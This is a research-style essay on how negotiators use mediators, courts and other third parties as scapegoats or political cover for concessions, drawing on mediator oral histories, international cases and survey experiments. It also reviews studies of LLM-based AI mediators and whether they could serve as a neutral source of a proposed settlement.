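### What mediators say about being blamed

The Community Relations Service, part of the US Justice Department, mediates racial and ethnic disputes. Interviewers for the Civil Rights Mediation Oral History Project asked some of the Service's mediators whether they had ever served as a scapegoat or helped a party save face.

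Nancy Ferrell said she had often let police chiefs blame her. Chiefs who wanted her help with training or new policies felt they could not admit this to their officers, so they told them a woman from the Justice Department was making them do it. She had no power to make them do anything, and the chiefs knew it. She thought this wasn't the best way to start, but that it was a start. Martin Walsh likewise told officials they could say the Justice Department wanted them to act.

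The Department's name probably made the story easier to believe. In an interview on Civil Rights Mediation, a mediator explained that they introduced themselves to local officials by saying "this is the Justice Department," rather than as Community Relations Service mediators bound by confidentiality. An officer who heard that the Justice Department was behind a new policy could easily suppose that the chief had no choice. The union leader could not tell her members the same story, because they know that a mediator cannot impose a pay rise.

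When an interviewer asked how she could go back to officers who resented her, Ferrell answered that most of them came to see the benefit. They used to enter certain housing projects in groups of four or five squad cars, but after working with residents they were willing to go alone. The chief got the policy started by blaming Ferrell, but it took good results to win the officers over. If the policy had failed, he might have needed the excuse for much longer.

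Other mediators took the blame for a meeting rather than for its outcome. Bob Ensley told reluctant parties to blame him if the talks failed, since he had asked them to attend. Leo Cardenas recalled that people would "let" him meet a school superintendent while warning him that it wouldn't work. This made it safer for the parties to meet, but nobody had yet conceded anything on the dispute itself.

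Dick Salem's example comes from Wounded Knee, a reservation village in South Dakota that members of the American Indian Movement had occupied. During a truce, the two sides agreed to open talks at noon in a teepee between their lines. Salem had asked the chief federal negotiator, Kent Frizzell, to wait for a radio call. With about 50 reporters watching, Frizzell flew in before the call and announced that the talks would run on "white man's time". Salem told him that federal personnel had helped cause the delay by breaching the ceasefire, and Frizzell agreed to leave for half an hour. Salem then falsely told one of the movement's leaders that he himself had given Frizzell the wrong time. The talks began later that day.

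Salem took the blame for an insult, which is closer to taking the blame for harm than for a concession. Still, his story gave the movement's leaders a reason not to walk out, and Frizzell did not have to apologise.

Not every mediator recognised the role. Bob Hughes did not recall parties using him as a scapegoat, and Ernest Jones could not think of a specific case. Will Reed said that parties used him this way "very seldom" and that he wouldn't allow it, but he then described occasions when he and his colleagues had agreed to it. Regional directors sometimes made it part of the plan.

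Hughes did help a school board with a similar problem. The board had to reverse its position on a middle school without appearing to give in to the community's demands. Somebody in the mediation suggested holding hearings at the four or so schools that sent pupils there, so that parents could speak and vote on paper. Hughes arranged the hearings, and a mathematics professor tallied the votes. Parents clearly supported reinstating the school, and the board accepted an agreement based on the result. The board could say it was following the parents, so it didn't need to blame Hughes.

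These interviews are better evidence of what mediators do than of whether it works. The interviewees were the mediators, and they were often answering a question that already contained the word "scapegoat". The interviewers did not ask Ferrell's police officers whether they had believed their chiefs.

### Answering in private

Commercial mediators have a more formal method, often called a mediator's proposal. Parties may ask for one at the end of a failed session or some time later, as the Ontario Bar Association explains in *Getting past impasse*. The version described in *getting past impasse with mediator settlement recommendations*, from the International Academy of Mediators, works like this:

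1. The mediator recommends the same terms to both sides.
2. Each side tells the mediator privately whether it accepts those terms.
3. If both accept, the mediator tells them so and they have a settlement.
4. If either refuses, the mediator tells both sides only that there is no deal.

Suppose the mediator recommends 6%, the union leader accepts and the employer refuses. If the employer learned that she had accepted, it could treat 6% as her new demand, and the next compromise between that and its own 4% would be 5%. Under the private procedure, the employer hears "no deal", which it would have heard whatever she had answered. It therefore learns nothing about her answer, and she can go back to asking for 8%.

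The procedure still has the weakness that Fanning found in Dunlop's similar proposal, because she can tell from "no deal" that the employer refused.

The procedure also protects her only if the deal fails. If both sides say yes, each learns that the other was willing to take 6%, and her members will see the settlement, so she still needs the mediator to take the blame. The mediator who wrote the IAM account says that parties accept most of his recommendations, but this is his own report of his record, and after a day of listening to both sides, a mediator can choose a figure that they are likely to accept anyway.

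The New York newspaper strike of 1965 shows why private answers matter. The mediator, Ted Kheel, published 30 pages of recommendations for settling a dispute between the New York Times and the Newspaper Guild. According to Time, both sides rejected them strategically, because if either had said yes, the other would have said no and tried to get more. Mayor Robert Wagner then suggested that they change their minds, and they quickly did.

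The Guild had demanded that all employees under its jurisdiction join the union, and the Times had refused. Kheel proposed a compromise, with compulsory membership in the commercial departments and free choice for editorial staff. A vice-president of the Times told Time that the company didn't like the settlement but would learn to live with it. Each side could attribute the terms to Kheel and its change of mind to the mayor. If each side had told Kheel privately whether it would accept the terms, they might have reached the same agreement without the public refusals.

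In international politics, a leader may even prepare the outsider's proposal himself. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey if he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba. President John F. Kennedy was open to the trade but did not want to be seen giving up an ally's defences under threat.

According to Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, he and Kennedy prepared a way out on 27 October. Rusk dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, calling for the removal of both sets of missiles. If Washington gave the signal, Cordier was to pass it to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who would issue it. Kennedy could then have accepted a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Khrushchev.

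Washington never gave the signal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, after Kennedy's brother Robert had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Because Kennedy kept this concession secret, he didn't need to explain it. Rusk revealed what historians call the "Cordier ploy" only in 1987, and the story depends heavily on his memory.

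The ploy suggests that experienced politicians thought a neutral source would make the same trade easier to accept. It doesn't show whether the public or Khrushchev would have been persuaded. The plan also carried a risk that an independent mediator's proposal does not, because if anyone had discovered that the UN's proposal came from Washington, Kennedy would have looked both willing to concede and anxious to hide it.

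The United Nations might also have failed to bring the two sides together. Nissioti cites success rates of 56.8% for mediators from small governments and 23.8% for those from international organisations. International organisations may get the harder disputes, so the gap doesn't prove that they mediate badly. But a leader who wants to accept a neutral proposal still needs the other side to accept it.

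### Threatening to blame whoever refuses

Mediators can also use blame as a threat. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, was trying to bring Israel, Syria and the Palestinians to a peace conference in Madrid. He threatened to blame any party that wrecked the process or, as he described it, to leave a dead cat on its doorstep. Siniver (2022), in *The Power to Blame as a Source of Leverage*, calls this the exact opposite of scapegoating, which he illustrates with Lord Carrington's mediation over Rhodesia in 1979.

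Baker used the threat against all three parties, and they all went to Madrid. He repeatedly called the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, the main obstacle to progress, until the Syrian foreign minister begged one of Baker's aides never to say such things again. He complained to Congress about Israeli settlements while the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, was resisting the conference. When the Palestinian delegation raised last-minute reservations, Baker told them he was finished with them, and his aide Dennis Ross recalled that they immediately dropped their demand.

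Siniver argues that a mediator's threat to blame a party publicly works under three conditions. The mediator must keep it as a last resort, the party must believe it, and the party must be too weak at home or abroad to bear the blame. The mediator should also threaten only one party at a time, because blaming both looks desperate. Kofi Annan publicly blamed the Syrian government, the opposition and the UN Security Council during his attempt to end the Syrian civil war in 2012, and eventually had to give up.

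President Barack Obama fared no better when he blamed the Israelis, nor did President Donald Trump when he blamed the Palestinians. Siniver says both did so too early and against leaders who felt secure enough to resist. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, boasted about withstanding Obama's pressure. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, would have strengthened his rivals in Hamas by giving way to Trump.

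The effect of Baker's threats is hard to separate from that of his other advantages. Shamir needed American help to absorb immigrants from the former Soviet bloc, and Washington was withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees. Syria had lost Soviet support, and the Palestine Liberation Organization was nearly bankrupt. They might have gone to Madrid even without his threats. A mediator in a pay dispute has no loan guarantees to withhold. Siniver notes that in Kydd's model, a powerless mediator's threat to cast blame depends on the parties wanting to impress some powerful audience.

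If the mediator tells the newspapers that the union leader wrecked a fair settlement at 6%, commuters who want the strike to end may turn against her, but members who want 8% may admire her for refusing. The threat to blame her publicly is therefore most useful when the union depends on public support. It could also give her an excuse for accepting 6%, since she could tell the members that refusing would have turned the public against them. But she would be admitting that she gave way under pressure, which she did not want the employer to conclude.

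## How leaders use courts and institutions as cover before their publics

Union members judge a settlement by whether their leader was loyal to them and bargained well, and they can vote her out if they are dissatisfied. The employer's managers know when she made concessions and what she got in return, but most members know only that she demanded 8% and came back with 6%.

Members who saw little of the talks can't easily check their negotiator's account, and they have reason to doubt it because she wants to keep her job. They can more easily check a decision published by somebody else, such as an arbitration panel's award of 6%. Political scientists call a scapegoat like the panel "political cover". It is usually an institution whose ruling or proposal a negotiator can cite to her constituents to justify a concession.

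An arbitration award protects her better against a charge of disloyalty than one of incompetence. She can show that she did not volunteer the last two points, but the members can still ask why she agreed to arbitration or argued the case so badly.

Most research on political cover concerns governments that give up territory or change a trade policy. The cover comes from courts and international organisations, so this research provides no direct evidence about machines.

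### Going to court over territory

A government that gives up land in a negotiated deal does so voluntarily, and its opponents at home will say so. If an international court orders the same transfer, the government can say it is obeying the law. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argued that leaders who expect high audience costs from a negotiated concession will therefore seek a legal ruling instead.

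They tested the argument on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory, comparing rounds in which leaders turned to a court or arbitrators with those in which they kept negotiating. Leaders were more likely to choose the legal route when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition, and also when the dispute mattered a great deal to people at home.

Both results fit the idea of political cover. A dictator with no opposition has little need for an excuse, and neither does a leader giving up territory that the public has never heard of. But the results show only what leaders do and, at most, what they expect their publics to think. A leader may go to court because she believes voters will forgive a loss ordered by judges, and then find that they don't. The talks also can't show how the same voters would have reacted if she had negotiated the same loss.

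Leaders also go to court for reasons other than cover. Christina Davis argues in *Why Adjudicate?* that democratic governments under pressure at home take legal action to show resolve, because domestic interests prefer a public lawsuit to an informal settlement. Her evidence comes from trade, but a territorial dispute that the public cares about could create the same pressure. Accountable leaders would then go to court more often even if none of them wanted an excuse to concede. A government may also go to court to keep a border dispute from damaging trade with its neighbour.

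Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) argue in *Bringing Law to the Table* that the law can also help by giving negotiators a focal point, a solution that both sides converge on because it stands out from the alternatives. They expect this to happen when the legal principles are clear and one state has the stronger claim, with that state getting the better terms. If both governments can predict where a court would draw the line, they may agree on that line without needing anyone to blame.

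Allee and Huth's companion article, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006), considers political cover alongside a legal explanation of this kind and a realist one based on power and security. According to the article, governments resolved dozens of territorial disputes through arbitration or courts during the twentieth century. These cases show that governments use the method, but they are a small number for distinguishing between three explanations that often make the same prediction.

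### Trade disputes and the need for a vote

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives governments a clearer choice between a deal and a ruling. When one member complains about another's trade policy, the government that has to answer the complaint has 60 days to reach a settlement. If it fails, the dispute can go to a panel and then, on appeal, to the Appellate Body. About 53% of the disputes brought between 1995 and 2014 ended in a third-party ruling, according to figures cited by Lim and Lee (2022), in *Why Not Bargain?*

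Lim and Lee argue that governments facing a complaint often let it go to a ruling because they want cover for a concession. They expect this when the dispute is already prominent or when an election is near. Even an obscure dispute becomes risky during a campaign, because the opposition can publicise a concession and present it as weakness towards a foreign rival. Lim and Lee tested the argument on WTO disputes from 1995 to 2017 and report that the results support it.

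In their account, a government that refuses to settle shows the public that it is resolute, and when the ruling goes against it, it can point to the WTO to justify changing its policy. The union leader could do something similar by taking her 8% demand to arbitration, arguing for it as hard as she can, and accepting an award of 6%. Watching her fight might impress her members more than seeing her accept a mediator's proposal without one, but she would also risk the panel awarding 5%.

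The timing of elections allows another explanation. A government that faces voters in three months may simply want to postpone the concession until after the vote, and a long legal case would do that even if nobody believed the WTO was to blame.

Judges can find that a trade measure breaks the rules while still approving of much of it, for instance by accepting that the government had a legitimate aim. The government can then tell its critics that the judges objected only to the details. Creamer (2016), in *Dilemmas of Delegation*, assessed how far rulings validated the losing government's measure, and whether more validation made the government comply more often or sooner.

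Validation made no observable difference when the executive could comply by itself. When compliance required legislation, governments whose measures had received more validation were more likely to comply and did so faster. Cover therefore seems to help most when a leader needs other people's votes. A favourable paragraph in an arbitration award may not affect whether the union leader signs the 6% agreement if she can do so alone, but it gives her supporters something to quote if the agreement has to pass a ballot.

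This finding is about legislators' consent, not public opinion. An executive that could act alone may have complied readily with or without cover, so the result doesn't show that voters ignored the cover in those cases. Creamer's version of cover also differs from blaming the court, because a government that quotes the judges' approval is claiming that its policy was mostly right, not that it had no choice.

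Courts also have to consider their own reputation. Creamer found that WTO panels defer less to national policies only when the dispute system has relatively strong support among the organisation's members. If every losing government blamed the court, that support might fall, and the court might become more reluctant to issue the rulings that governments need as excuses. A mediator in a single pay dispute can take the blame more easily than a court, which has to go on hearing cases.

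### Asking the public

Survey experiments can test constituents' reactions more directly. Researchers describe the same concession to everybody but randomly vary how it came about, so any difference in approval must come from that variation. In one online experiment, 494 people in India read about a fictitious border dispute. They were more willing to support territorial concessions when an international court was involved, which is what political cover requires. But the court also changed how fair they thought the compromise was, so it is unclear whether they excused the government or just liked the terms better.

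In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) report a 2015 survey of the Chinese public, which many analysts consider hostile to compromise. They asked about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested several ways Chinese leaders might make backing down more acceptable: accepting United Nations mediation, threatening economic sanctions in place of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, and pointing to the economic costs of war. Each raised approval above the level for backing down without such a justification. Backing down under American military threats did not raise approval, and the threats may even have made the public more hostile.

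The American threat failed as an excuse, even though it was arguably the best on the list at showing that the leader had no choice. It probably failed because giving in to a threat is humiliating in itself. Two of the successful justifications, peacefulness and the cost of war, blamed nobody and gave a reason to think the concession was right. United Nations mediation may have worked in the same way, by making the concession look responsible, and not because anyone blamed the United Nations for it.

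Whether these justifications work may depend on the dispute. A study of a crisis over Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast, found a backlash against de-escalation whatever the justification.

Researchers have studied blame for failures more closely than blame for concessions, and the results give reason to doubt that an outside institution will absorb it. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, asked whether governments escape blame for bank failures when the European Union (EU) supervises the banks. Earlier research suggested that they would. According to the paper's review of that research, governments can shift more blame to an agency that is more autonomous from ministers, and more to supranational EU bodies than to ones run jointly by governments.

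In a conjoint experiment in the summer of 2024, 1,724 adults in Germany chose between hypothetical parties running for the federal parliament. The profiles varied at random in features that included whether the party was in government, what had happened to the banks, and how supervision was divided between the national government and the EU.

Sadeh and colleagues found that a taxpayer-funded bailout reduced support for governing parties by 12 to 18 percent. The loss was larger when the EU dominated supervision, the opposite of what they had predicted. Giving the EU more authority did not protect the government among any group of voters they identified by region, class, education or political leaning. Eurosceptic governments could lose more than half of their vote, even though they might seem best placed to blame the EU.

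One possible explanation is that voters blamed the government for handing over its authority, as union members might blame a leader for choosing an agent carelessly. A Eurosceptic government looks especially inconsistent when it has left decisions about its banks to the EU.

The experiment has limits as evidence on excuses. It varied who had authority over the banks, not whether a government blamed the EU. Germany was also a deliberately difficult test, because its national supervisor is already formally independent and voters there may have had less reason to blame the government. Failure there therefore doesn't rule out success elsewhere. The union leader's case also differs from a bailout, which costs taxpayers money after something has gone wrong, because the union's members would receive a 6% rise.

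### Proposing the compromise oneself

A leader might do better to claim the compromise as her own. *The Power of Compromise* (Brutger, 2020) tested this in four survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. In the first three, one country invades another and the American president threatens to send in the military if the attack continues. The attack continues, but the president doesn't carry out the threat. In one version, all parties agree to a settlement that leaves the attacker with 20% of the contested territory. In another, the president orders the military not to engage, and the attacker takes the same 20%.

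In the first two experiments, approval of the president's handling of the crisis was 14 to 15 percentage points higher after the settlement. The president backed down from the same threat and the attacker gained the same land either way, so respondents were rewarding the compromise itself. Brutger considers such experiments a hard test because people read about the threat and the retreat moments apart and can hardly miss the inconsistency. They are an easier test in another respect, because no rival politician called the settlement a surrender.

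Brutger also varied who proposed the settlement. Members of the president's own party approved most when the president had proposed it rather than accepted the foreign leader's proposal. *The Power of Compromise* concludes that leaders can reduce or even eliminate the political damage at home from compromising by taking the initiative. Republican presidents had more room to do this because liberals were generally more supportive of compromise.

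In Brutger's experiments, either the president or the enemy proposed the settlement, never a neutral party. People tend to devalue an adversary's proposal, so the president's advantage may have come less from proposing the settlement than from not accepting the attacker's terms. The results therefore may not contradict the case for a scapegoat, which assumes that a leader does better if the concession was somebody else's idea.

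In the fourth experiment, a foreign company sues the United States before an international arbitration panel for more than $15 billion, and the administration settles for 20% of the claim. In two versions, the administration first says it will fight until the panel decides. Brutger varied whether the company or the administration then proposed the settlement, but in no version did the panel award the 20%. A version in which it did would have allowed a direct comparison between a leader taking responsibility for a concession and a tribunal imposing it.

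Brutger also points to the Agadir crisis of 1911. After Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, the British minister David Lloyd George publicly warned that Britain would not stand aside and be humiliated, and the press enthusiastically took up the warning. By September the government had softened its position. Germany eventually accepted land in the Congo, and France got its protectorate in Morocco. The British public did not punish the government for its retreat, and one historian argues that the government would have suffered if it had not changed course.

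If the union leader proposed 6% herself, she might impress her members by appearing to be in charge, but the employer could treat the offer as her new demand. Brutger's scenarios didn't include this risk because everyone accepted the settlement at once. A mediator's proposal is safer with the employer, so if both sides can see who made the proposal, she has to choose between that safety and a possibly better reception from her members.

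### Blame or fairness

A neutral proposal may also succeed because people think its terms are fair. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, asked a large national sample of Americans about a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They randomly varied how much of the territory each country got, whether negotiation or war decided the split, and how aggressively the Russian leader had spoken.

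Approval of the president was highest when a negotiated settlement divided the territory equally. It fell if the United States got more than half. Below half, people cared much more about the difference between 30% and 50% than about the difference between nothing and 30%. They seem to have judged the president by how close he came to a fair division, not just by how much he won.

The equal split probably appealed to people because neither country had done anything to earn the territory. Union members are unlikely to complain about getting too much, and they may think their work entitles them to 8%. Still, some may accept 6% because it is the midpoint, whoever suggests it.

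Aggressive rhetoric from the Russian leader also raised approval of the U.S. president after a successful war by 18 percentage points and lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half. Hostile language makes a compromise look imposed, and Gottfried and Trager connect the effect to research on "voice", which finds that people respond much better to an outcome when they have had a say in it.

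The best proof that a leader is not to blame is that she had no say in the decision, but people dislike outcomes in which their side had no say. A court may partly avoid this problem by hearing both sides before it decides. By contrast, the American threat in Quek and Johnston's survey left China's leaders little choice and gave them no voice.

Asking people why they approve will not settle whether blame or fairness matters more. Brutger asked respondents how much the president's reputation would suffer and whether they felt proud, worried, frightened, angry or hopeful. Each answer statistically accounted for between 20% and 58% of the advantage of compromise. The six shares add up to 232%, which is possible because they overlap and Brutger analysed each one separately. Someone who thinks a settlement is fair, for example, will probably also think better of the leader who signed it.

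A better experiment would change fairness and responsibility separately. Suppose that every participant reads that a union leader demanded 8% and settled for 6%. Half read that she proposed the 6% herself, and half that a neutral third party did. The gap in approval between the two halves is the benefit of the third party. The experimenters can then see what happens to that benefit when they change the rest of the story:

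| Change to the story | If the third party takes the blame | If the third party makes the terms look fair |
|---|---|---|
| Members learn that similar unions got 7% | The benefit remains, because she still has someone to blame | The benefit shrinks, because the terms now look unfair |
| The third party's decision is binding and not just a suggestion | The benefit grows, because she could not refuse | The benefit stays about the same |
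| The leader says that 6% is right, and not that she had no choice | The benefit shrinks, because she has accepted responsibility | The benefit stays the same or grows |

The separation would be imperfect, because people may think a binding decision is fairer, assuming that a panel with that much power must have considered the case carefully. The experimenters should therefore ask participants how fair the terms seem and who was responsible for them, and check that each change affected the intended judgement. They should also include a version in which the employer proposes the 6%, to distinguish the advantage of a neutral source from the disadvantage of a hostile one.

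The answer would affect what the leader should say and whom she should ask for help. If the benefit comes from shifting blame, she needs a third party she plainly could not control, and she should avoid praising its decision. If it comes from fairness, she can defend 6% in her own name and cite the third party as a witness, but the members have to believe it was impartial and understood their case.

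## An AI mediator as the source of the proposal

An AI mediator begins by asking each side for its account. In the pay dispute, the union leader might type her case into a private chat and admit that she would settle for 6%, while the employer does the same in another. The mediator then follows the talks, intervenes when they go badly, drafts terms and asks both sides whether they accept. Recent systems do this with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *Roles AI Is and Should Be Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026), researchers have found that ChatGPT is strongest on procedure, especially in understanding what its users need.

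The mediator has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in simulated negotiations, such as a contract deadlock between a drug company and a health insurer, with LLMs playing every party. Another LLM scored the parties' agreement after each message, which showed how quickly the mediator reacted when agreement fell. With the most stubborn parties, a mediator built on research into social intelligence raised agreement by 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for a generic one. Simulated parties have no pride to protect and no members to face, so the result is little evidence of why people refuse to concede.

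Finally, the mediator asks each party to respond to the proposal. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), each simulated disputant receives the final proposal and must accept it, reject it or say that it is undecided, and briefly explain why. Real negotiators could answer an AI in private, as they do when a human mediator recommends terms.

Older, simpler software relied on blind bidding, which insurers began to use in the 1990s. Each side enters a figure that the other can't see. If the figures overlap or come close enough, the program announces a settlement, usually halfway between them. Otherwise it discloses neither figure.

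Blind bidding helps negotiators save face by hiding their offers, but it hides them only when the bidding fails. Suppose the leader enters 5.5% and the employer enters 6.5%, so the program announces 6%. She knows that 6% is the midpoint, so she can work out that the employer offered 6.5%, and the employer can work out her 5.5% in the same way. She also can't blame the program for the figure, because it only averaged her number with the employer's and didn't assess what the right pay rise would be. An AI mediator that proposes 6% and gives reasons for it could keep the offers hidden if the talks fail and also take the blame for the settlement if they succeed.

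### The wrong jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) puts AI mediators into disputes with a real person on one side. In the study, 164 Americans each played an online seller whose customer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller said the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The seller and customer had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

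Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 by doing well on them. If either side walked away, the seller got no bonus. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every customer.

Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human novice recruited from the same crowd-work site, and the rest had an AI mediator made of two OpenAI models. The smaller model read each message and rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed an intervention. If the rating was above seven, the larger model wrote one. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points.

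One side or the other walked away from 26 of the 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47.3%), 32 of the 59 without a mediator (54.2%) and 29 of the 50 with a human mediator (58.0%). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53), so they are not statistically significant. With groups this small, the true walkaway rate with an AI mediator could plausibly be anywhere from 30 percentage points lower than with a human mediator to 8 points higher. GPT-4o played the customer, who could also walk away, so the rates partly reflect how it behaves when refused a refund.

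The effect on emotion was clearer. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke: the average score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators had no significant effect. Sellers also expressed more joy and compassion after the AI's messages, but the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure. An LLM assigned the scores, and when Hale and Gratch compared them with human ratings, they found moderate agreement for anger and compassion but almost none for fear and sadness.

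The AI mediators may also have helped the two sides find trades. For example, a seller who cares most about a bad review can give a refund in exchange for its removal, and both sides gain if the customer cares more about the money. In disputes with plenty of room for such trades, pairs with an AI mediator did better jointly than pairs with a human one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

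The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, the AI offered a choice between an apology in return for 20% store credit and returning the jersey for a full refund. A human mediator told the two sides only that they would both have to compromise.

The AI's readiness to suggest a specific deal makes it a more useful scapegoat than the human novices, because a negotiator can't blame a mediator for terms it never proposed. But it becomes less useful if it suggests too many deals. The AI mediators intervened about seven times per dispute. If the union leader turns down three packages and accepts the fourth, her members can reasonably say that she chose it.

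The experiment did not test whether anyone used the mediator as an excuse. Under its rules, the seller or the customer had to make the final offer, even if the idea came from the mediator. The sellers had no constituents and apparently learned which parties were AI only when the researchers debriefed them. Hale and Gratch also compared the AI with novices, and say that using it in high-stakes cases would require a comparison with trained mediators.

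An AI mediator may also protect face by keeping a dispute calmer. Hale and Gratch cite earlier research that found parties to online disputes were less likely to settle when one angrily attacked the other's face. A mediator that prevents an insult leaves the union leader with less humiliation to answer for, even if none of the blame for the 6% shifts to the mediator.

### The same advice from a robot

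An experiment in Denmark, from before the release of ChatGPT, kept the mediator's advice the same and changed who delivered it. The researchers recruited 286 people to negotiate in pairs over the break-up of a technology company. After 15 minutes, each negotiator either took a break or had a private session with one of three mediators: mediation software on a screen, a person using the same software, or a humanlike robot operated by someone in the next room.

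Pairs with the robot reached agreement more often than pairs with the human mediator, though not significantly more often than pairs with the screen. Pairs with the robot also found more solutions that benefited both sides. The researchers suspected that the robot's novelty had made people more inventive. They suggested using robots in especially hostile disputes, partly because the parties may find a robot easier to discard than a person.

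This experiment provides only indirect support for the idea that both sides can use a robot mediator as a scapegoat and discard it afterwards. A human operator spoke through the robot, and the advice was about how to negotiate, so no negotiator accepted terms proposed by a robot. Participants were also no more likely to credit the robot with a fair agreement than to credit the other mediators.

### Using an AI mediator and hearing about one

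In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2026) separated two jobs that an AI mediator usually combines. In an online experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea, either a person or a chatbot ran the mediation, and either a person or an AI drafted the settlement. The setting was court-attached mediation, where the parties remain free to refuse.

Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They often judged the AI's proposals fairer and more accurate than ones people wrote. Yet neither the chatbot nor the AI-drafted proposal significantly changed their willingness to accept the terms or their satisfaction with the mediation.

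The fall in scepticism is of limited help to the union leader. She would spend weeks with the AI mediator and might come to trust it, but most of her members would only hear about it afterwards, so their attitudes would be closer to those of Park's participants at the start of the experiment. She could let members try the system before the talks begin, although Park's results concern the parties to a dispute and may not apply to the people they represent.

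How she explains the AI may matter too. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* reports that general explanations of how a system works increased acceptance when a chatbot ran the mediation, but that case-specific explanations backfired when a person had written the proposal. So she might do better to describe how the mediator generally reaches its figures than to defend every step that led to 6%, though nobody has tested this on union members.

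*AI vs. Human Mediation in Negotiations* (Li, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared AI suggestions that came directly with AI suggestions that a person could pass on or withhold. Pairs of Americans had up to three attempts to divide a sum of money, and the suggestions arrived after a rejected offer. In the second round, 62% of the remaining pairs agreed when the suggestions came directly from the AI, and 87.5% agreed when a person decided whether to pass them on. Few pairs got that far, so the difference may be due to chance, but it may also mean that people accept an AI's figure more readily from a person.

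Li concludes that both kinds of mediation made people more satisfied and less angry. The raw averages do not fit this conclusion well, because people in the AI group were slightly less satisfied and angrier than those who had no mediator. Evidence from real disputes would be more useful. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong and Fudan University preregistered a field experiment, *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (2024), in which borrowers and lenders would have their own money at stake.

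### Does the negotiator feel less weak?

No study seems to have measured whether accepting an AI's proposal makes negotiators feel or look less weak. In 1970, Pruitt and Johnson found that students felt less weak when they conceded at a mediator's suggestion, but nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with an AI making the suggestion.

The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which collected 98 disputes over the same jersey, this time with people as the seller, the customer and the mediator. Afterwards the sellers and customers filled in a questionnaire. One of its scales measured how they felt about themselves, including whether they had kept face, acted on their principles and negotiated competently.

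The researchers then asked an LLM where it would have intervened in each dispute. Disputants felt slightly better about themselves when the human mediator had intervened at points similar to the LLM's (p = 0.035), but this similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Similarity in the reasons for intervening made no significant difference (p = 0.195). No disputant dealt with an AI mediator, so this suggests at most that good timing may help people save face, whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

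Experimenters could test this directly and cheaply by stalling a negotiation, as Pruitt and Johnson did, and then suggesting the same halfway figure to everybody. They would tell some participants that the figure came from an AI, others that it came from a human mediator, and the rest that it came from their opponent, then ask those who accepted how weak they felt. They should also let a real opponent make a demand in a second negotiation, because the union leader needs to know what the employer will ask for next year.

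### What mediators would not hand over

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen were interested in an AI that could support a session without taking it over. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, and one mediator said drafting could take seven hours.

The mediators were more protective of the decision and of the human contact that leads to it. One mediator, Owen, said that an AI might suggest options but that only the parties could decide. Another, Lina, did not believe a machine could replace the emotion, understanding and trust that mediation involves. She thought AI could more easily replace judges, because a judge sifts evidence and decides who is right.

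Trust affects what people are willing to admit. One husband told his mediator only after the session that his wife was verbally abusive, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that people would confide in an AI in the same way. But weak players in the experiment by Casella and colleagues were more honest with a computer than with their opponents. Those players only had to admit to a low number in a game, which is much easier than describing a marriage. Revealing the smallest pay rise one would accept is probably somewhere in between.

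If Lina is right about judges, AI may be poor at the work mediators most want to keep but still good enough to serve as a scapegoat. The union leader needs a number from outside, with reasons her members will believe, whether or not she feels the AI understands her. A human mediator could therefore run the talks and build trust, and have the AI propose 6%.

Sophie, one of the mediators, already wanted an AI for a similar purpose. She handles divorces, and said that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do in another process, but that as a mediator she can't tell them so. An AI could be a "second voice" that gives them the odds. The parties would blame the AI for the bad news, and she would remain neutral. Unlike most of her colleagues, she could imagine mediators one day just supervising AI-led sessions.

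But an outside proposal can also make a concession harder. Lina described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement number that anchored and stalled the negotiation. If an AI mediator suggested 7% in the first week of the pay talks and the employer refused to go above 6%, the leader would be worse off, because her members could say she had accepted less than a neutral machine had recommended.

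### Who sets it up

An AI mediator does what its instructions, data and training lead it to do, so members will ask who chose it. If the employer pays for the system, members have an obvious reason to distrust its proposal of 6%. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that the maker's incentives matter too. An AI whose maker earns a fee for each agreement may favour quick settlements, and so favour whichever side can decide fastest. Mediators who use a system heavily may also have more influence on its later training than the parties do.

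The AI's instructions affect how much cover the leader gets, even if both sides have agreed on them. If the AI is told to find a figure that both sides will accept, it has to rely on what they admit in private. It doesn't need those admissions if it is told to find out what comparable unions received, so the members learn less about their leader from that proposal.

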